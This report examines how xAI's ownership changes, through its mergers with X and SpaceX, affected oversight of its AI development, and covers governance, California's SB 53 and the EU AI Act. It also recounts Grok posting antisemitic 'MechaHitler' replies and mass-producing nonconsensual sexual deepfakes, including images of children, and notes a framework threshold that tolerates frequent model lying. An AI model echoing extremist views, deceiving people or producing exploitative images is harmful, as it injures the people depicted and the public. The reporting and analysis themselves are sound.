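In October Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea," and both companies then confirmed they had formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, and Tesla's was to explore a deeper relationship between the companies.

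Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, objected that the deal would dilute every shareholder except Musk. Someone who owned stock in only one of the companies would have held a smaller percentage of the combined company, but would also have gained part of the other business, so any loss would have depended on the price.

Musk could have approved a merger with Tesla on SpaceX's side with his own votes. Paying in stock would not have threatened his control, since SpaceX would need to issue nearly 42 billion more Class A shares to reduce him to half of the votes, more than its charter allows. Tesla's side required the support of half of its shares, a threshold Musk acknowledged in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026). He held about 20 percent, so he would have needed the owners of roughly three-eighths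 of the remaining shares.

On 30 November, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the companies could agree on an all-stock merger by the end of the year. A week later, *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the talks had ended because the committees failed to agree on valuation and other terms, and that SpaceX had dissolved its committee and said it would continue on its own. Tesla's shares fell by more than 8 percent in early trading, while SpaceX's rose about 2 percent before the market opened. Traders seem to have expected a price that favored Tesla's shareholders.

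The talks are the best evidence so far that directors of Musk's companies can hold out over price. Neither xAI merger is known to have involved a comparable negotiation. But the talks are weaker evidence that SpaceX's board can restrain Musk, because the companies have not explained which committee refused the other's terms, or whether Musk wanted to go ahead at a price that one committee rejected. Tesla's committee also knew that any deal would need the support of shareholders whom Musk could not outvote, whereas he can outvote all other shareholders at SpaceX.

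## What did the mergers change for oversight of xAI's AI development?

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is very unlikely to have removed a strong internal check, since xAI's previous parent had only one director. xAI had also dropped its legal commitment to the public good well before either deal, and Grok was already running inside X. SpaceX had no board committee for AI safety when it listed, but the merger added a larger board, public filings and a richer company for regulators and claimants to pursue. However, xAI no longer had to persuade outside investors to keep funding it. Governments have put the most pressure on xAI so far, mostly using powers that did not depend on who owned it.

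### The public benefit commitment

Musk registered xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. xAI promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment," according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. It had to consider the interests of employees and others it dealt with, have an outsider assess its compliance every year, and publish a report on its public impact.

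Users and campaign groups could not have sued xAI for ignoring these duties, because Nevada law reserves such lawsuits mainly for the company itself, its directors and its shareholders. Outsiders could at least have checked the annual report.

xAI had given up the status by May 2024, about ten months before the X merger. CNBC reported the change from Nevada corporate records in August 2025, after the X merger, which makes it easy to mistake the merger for the cause.

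### Three periods compared

Two laws on advanced AI models took effect while X.AI Holdings owned xAI. The EU's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in January 2026. Several of the changes below result from these laws and would have happened under any owner.

| Check | Before March 2025 | Under X.AI Holdings | Under SpaceX |
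|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside could stop a release | Musk, sole director when xAI was formed | The parent's sole director, most likely Musk | Musk as chief executive, or a board that he can replace |
| What the company had to publish | A yearly benefit report, until it dropped the status | Information on new models under EU law, then a safety framework and model reports under California law | The same, plus SpaceX's securities filings |
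| Who outside could sue or investigate | Regulators and people harmed by Grok | The same, plus California's attorney general under SB 53 | The same, plus EU officials enforcing the AI Act and, within strict limits, public shareholders |
| Safety staff and framework | A draft framework in February 2025 | A final framework in August 2025, and reportedly two or three safety staff for most of that year | The same legal duty to have a framework, and new managers from SpaceX |

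According to SpaceX's registration statement, the whole board oversees risk, so the directors have to cover AI along with rockets, satellites and the company's finances. OpenAI's board, by comparison, set up a safety and security committee in 2024 with the power to delay releases.

Eight directors are still better than one, because they can question managers, ask for test results and put a risky release on the agenda. A majority could legally order xAI to hold back a model, but Musk could then replace those directors. The larger board is more likely to help when Musk doesn't know about a problem than when he knows and wants to go ahead.

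### The safety framework and the people behind it

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for and handles severe risks from its most capable models. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies each promised to write one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version on 20 August 2025, six weeks after it had released Grok 4.

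In its August framework, xAI aimed for Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also set a very loose limit on lying, aiming for Grok to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

xAI issued another version dated 31 December 2025, one day before SB 53 made such a document compulsory. SpaceX did not buy the company until February, so the law is the better explanation for that update.

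The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave xAI a D for safety in both July and December 2025. The best company in each round got a C+. Both grades date from the X.AI Holdings period. They show little change during that period and do not measure how SpaceX has managed xAI since.

Before the merger with SpaceX, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year. The comparison may understate how many people worked on safety, because staff elsewhere at xAI and X also dealt with harmful content, but two or three people could not have tested many releases in depth.

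CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was "a dead org" at the company. This account fits the staffing figures, though former employees can have grievances. The departures came before the SpaceX merger, so the merger did not cause them, but SpaceX inherited a depleted safety team.

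### What California and the EU require

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates include companies under the same control, so SpaceX's revenue would have counted toward xAI's total even without the merger. The AI segment's revenue alone was well above the threshold.

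As California enacted it, the law requires a developer of that size to do the following.

- Publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- Send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
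- Give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and not retaliate against those who do.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SpaceX's AI segment took in that much about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a release decision. The published framework may matter more, since a false statement in it could also cause trouble with investors.

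The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It must still meet the legal duties those two chapters cover and show by other means that it does.

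The European Commission has been able to fine model developers under the AI Act since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SpaceX named the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act among laws that could raise its costs. It warned that restrictions under such laws could delay or halt new systems and force it to change or withdraw features.

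SB 53 would have done little about the harms Grok is best known for, its antisemitic posts and deepfakes. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The posts and deepfakes did not meet that definition, so the authorities turned to laws on online platforms, privacy, consumer protection and child abuse.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

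On 4 July 2025 Musk said xAI had significantly improved Grok, whose answers he had considered too "woke." Four days later Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic replies. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. On 12 July it apologized and blamed a change to the code around the model. The change had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo the tone and views of users' posts, including extremist ones.

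Outside authorities took little action against xAI. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the company to the European Commission. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced she was leaving the day after the posts, but neither she nor the company linked her departure to them.

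Grok's close connection to X made the harm worse. By xAI's own account, Grok was imitating X posts, and X then showed the results to the public immediately, without human review. But Musk's two companies had built the feature that failed while they were still separate. X began letting users call Grok into public threads in early March 2025, a few weeks before the merger.

Joint ownership probably sped up the response, since nobody had to negotiate with a supplier before switching off the replies. It also meant that no independent platform could suspend Grok and demand proof of a fix. X might have done that to another company's chatbot, but Musk's control of both businesses made it unlikely to do so to Grok even before the merger.

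### The sexual deepfakes

By May 2025, users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In late December, such requests became very popular on X. Users would reply to a photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Bloomberg reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour from Grok over 24 hours in early January. That rate was 84 times that of the five largest deepfake websites combined.

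Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images among the pictures at 23,000 or more. The figure is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate made from a sample. It counts sexualized images of children, a category that may be wider than the legal definition in some countries.

xAI and X responded in stages. On 9 January 2026 they limited image replies from Grok's X account to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use X's editing button or Grok's own app and website. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The same day xAI said that X users could no longer put real people in revealing clothing, but reporters found later that month that some still could. xAI restricted image generation on its app and website to subscribers by 19 March, and in June Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous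 women.

Governments that cut off access got the quickest results. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, the last two after the company introduced or promised new safeguards. Regulators with slower procedures opened investigations in Britain, Ireland, California and elsewhere, and French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

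Joint ownership explains only part of the harm. Wired reported in January that people were using Grok's separate website and app to make images far more graphic than those on X. The model and its weak safeguards would therefore have caused harm even without a social network. X added a supply of photographs and an audience for the results, including the people pictured. Grok gained its image-editing feature in March 2025, the month of the X merger, but the timing doesn't show that one led to the other.

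The connection also raised a legal problem for X. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The European Commission opened a case on Grok in January 2026 and had not decided it by early December. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's argument, X will have to include integrated AI products in its risk reports. This duty would have applied to Grok before the merger too, because the argument also covers systems that are only related to the platform.

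The EU's new ban on AI tools for making nude images took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing existing ones, and the still-unresolved Grok case supports that view. But the ban targets the tool itself, while the Digital Services Act applies mainly to platforms, and some of the worst images came from outside X.

Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. If they were right, the planned share sale would have given him a reason to make the problem worse. This remains a suspicion, and the deepfakes also brought lawsuits and temporary bans, which would normally lower a company's value.

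### What SpaceX has had to disclose

Several of these investigations were already public when SpaceX agreed to buy xAI. SpaceX later described them to investors in its registration statement, which disclosed investigations by regulators and police over sexualized images of adults and children, as well as proposed class actions. SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation and exploitative or nonconsensual images.

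It also described two inquiries with a wider scope. Ireland's data protection regulator is examining how Grok handles the personal data of Europeans, including children, within X. The US Federal Trade Commission has asked xAI and other large technology companies how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Neither inquiry arose from the merger, but as a private company xAI could have withheld their potential cost.

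SpaceX set aside money for some of these problems in its first quarterly report, on 4 August. It recorded $354 million for litigation losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable," according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The total is company-wide, and the disputes that Swift (2026) listed from the report include patent and privacy claims as well as the Grok deepfakes. This is about 2.4 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. It excludes any case whose cost SpaceX could not yet estimate, which may include the largest investigations.

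The merger could increase the fine for losing one of those cases. A fine under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. On 2025 figures, that would be about $190 million for the AI segment, which includes X, and $1.1 billion for all of SpaceX. The larger figure applies only if regulators are allowed to count the parent's revenue, which SpaceX could dispute in court.

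X's legal problems could affect Musk's other companies even before the merger. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X. SpaceX pointed out that it did not own X and that the two were connected only through Musk. SpaceX now owns X, so that defense would be harder to use if another court froze its assets over X's conduct.

### Does a listed parent make xAI more careful?

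Directors have real reasons to pay attention to Grok. A listed parent has to tell investors about serious legal risks, and it has more money to lose. SpaceX also earned about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from US federal agencies, so a scandal at xAI could in principle endanger contracts for rockets and satellites.

Investors and securities law are weaker checks on xAI's AI development than they look, because SpaceX's investors have little money at stake in Grok itself. The data-center rentals that bring in most of the AI segment's revenue could continue even if several countries banned Grok. Securities law also concerns harm to investors. A model could do considerable harm to the public without costing SpaceX enough to matter to its shareholders, who could not remove Musk in any case.

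The US government has so far used its influence to help Musk's companies. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn a €120 million EU fine over X's blue checkmarks and other matters unrelated to Grok (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In July it had moved to intervene in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and others over gas turbines at an xAI data center. The merger may not explain this support, since Musk and President Trump had repaired their relationship and the administration opposed Europe's digital rules more generally.

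The SpaceX merger removed some pressure on xAI. As a separate company losing billions of dollars a year, xAI had to keep raising money from outside investors, any of whom could have demanded better safeguards in return. SpaceX can now pay from its own funds. Investors had shown little sign of making such demands, however. Tesla invested in xAI in the same month that three governments blocked Grok.

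The merger also gave Google, as a SpaceX investor, a financial interest in xAI. Google's app store distributes both Grok and X, and SpaceX told investors that removal from Google's or Apple's store could materially limit its reach. In January, three US senators and a coalition of campaign groups asked Google and Apple to remove the apps. Google kept them in its store, but it made that choice before the merger.
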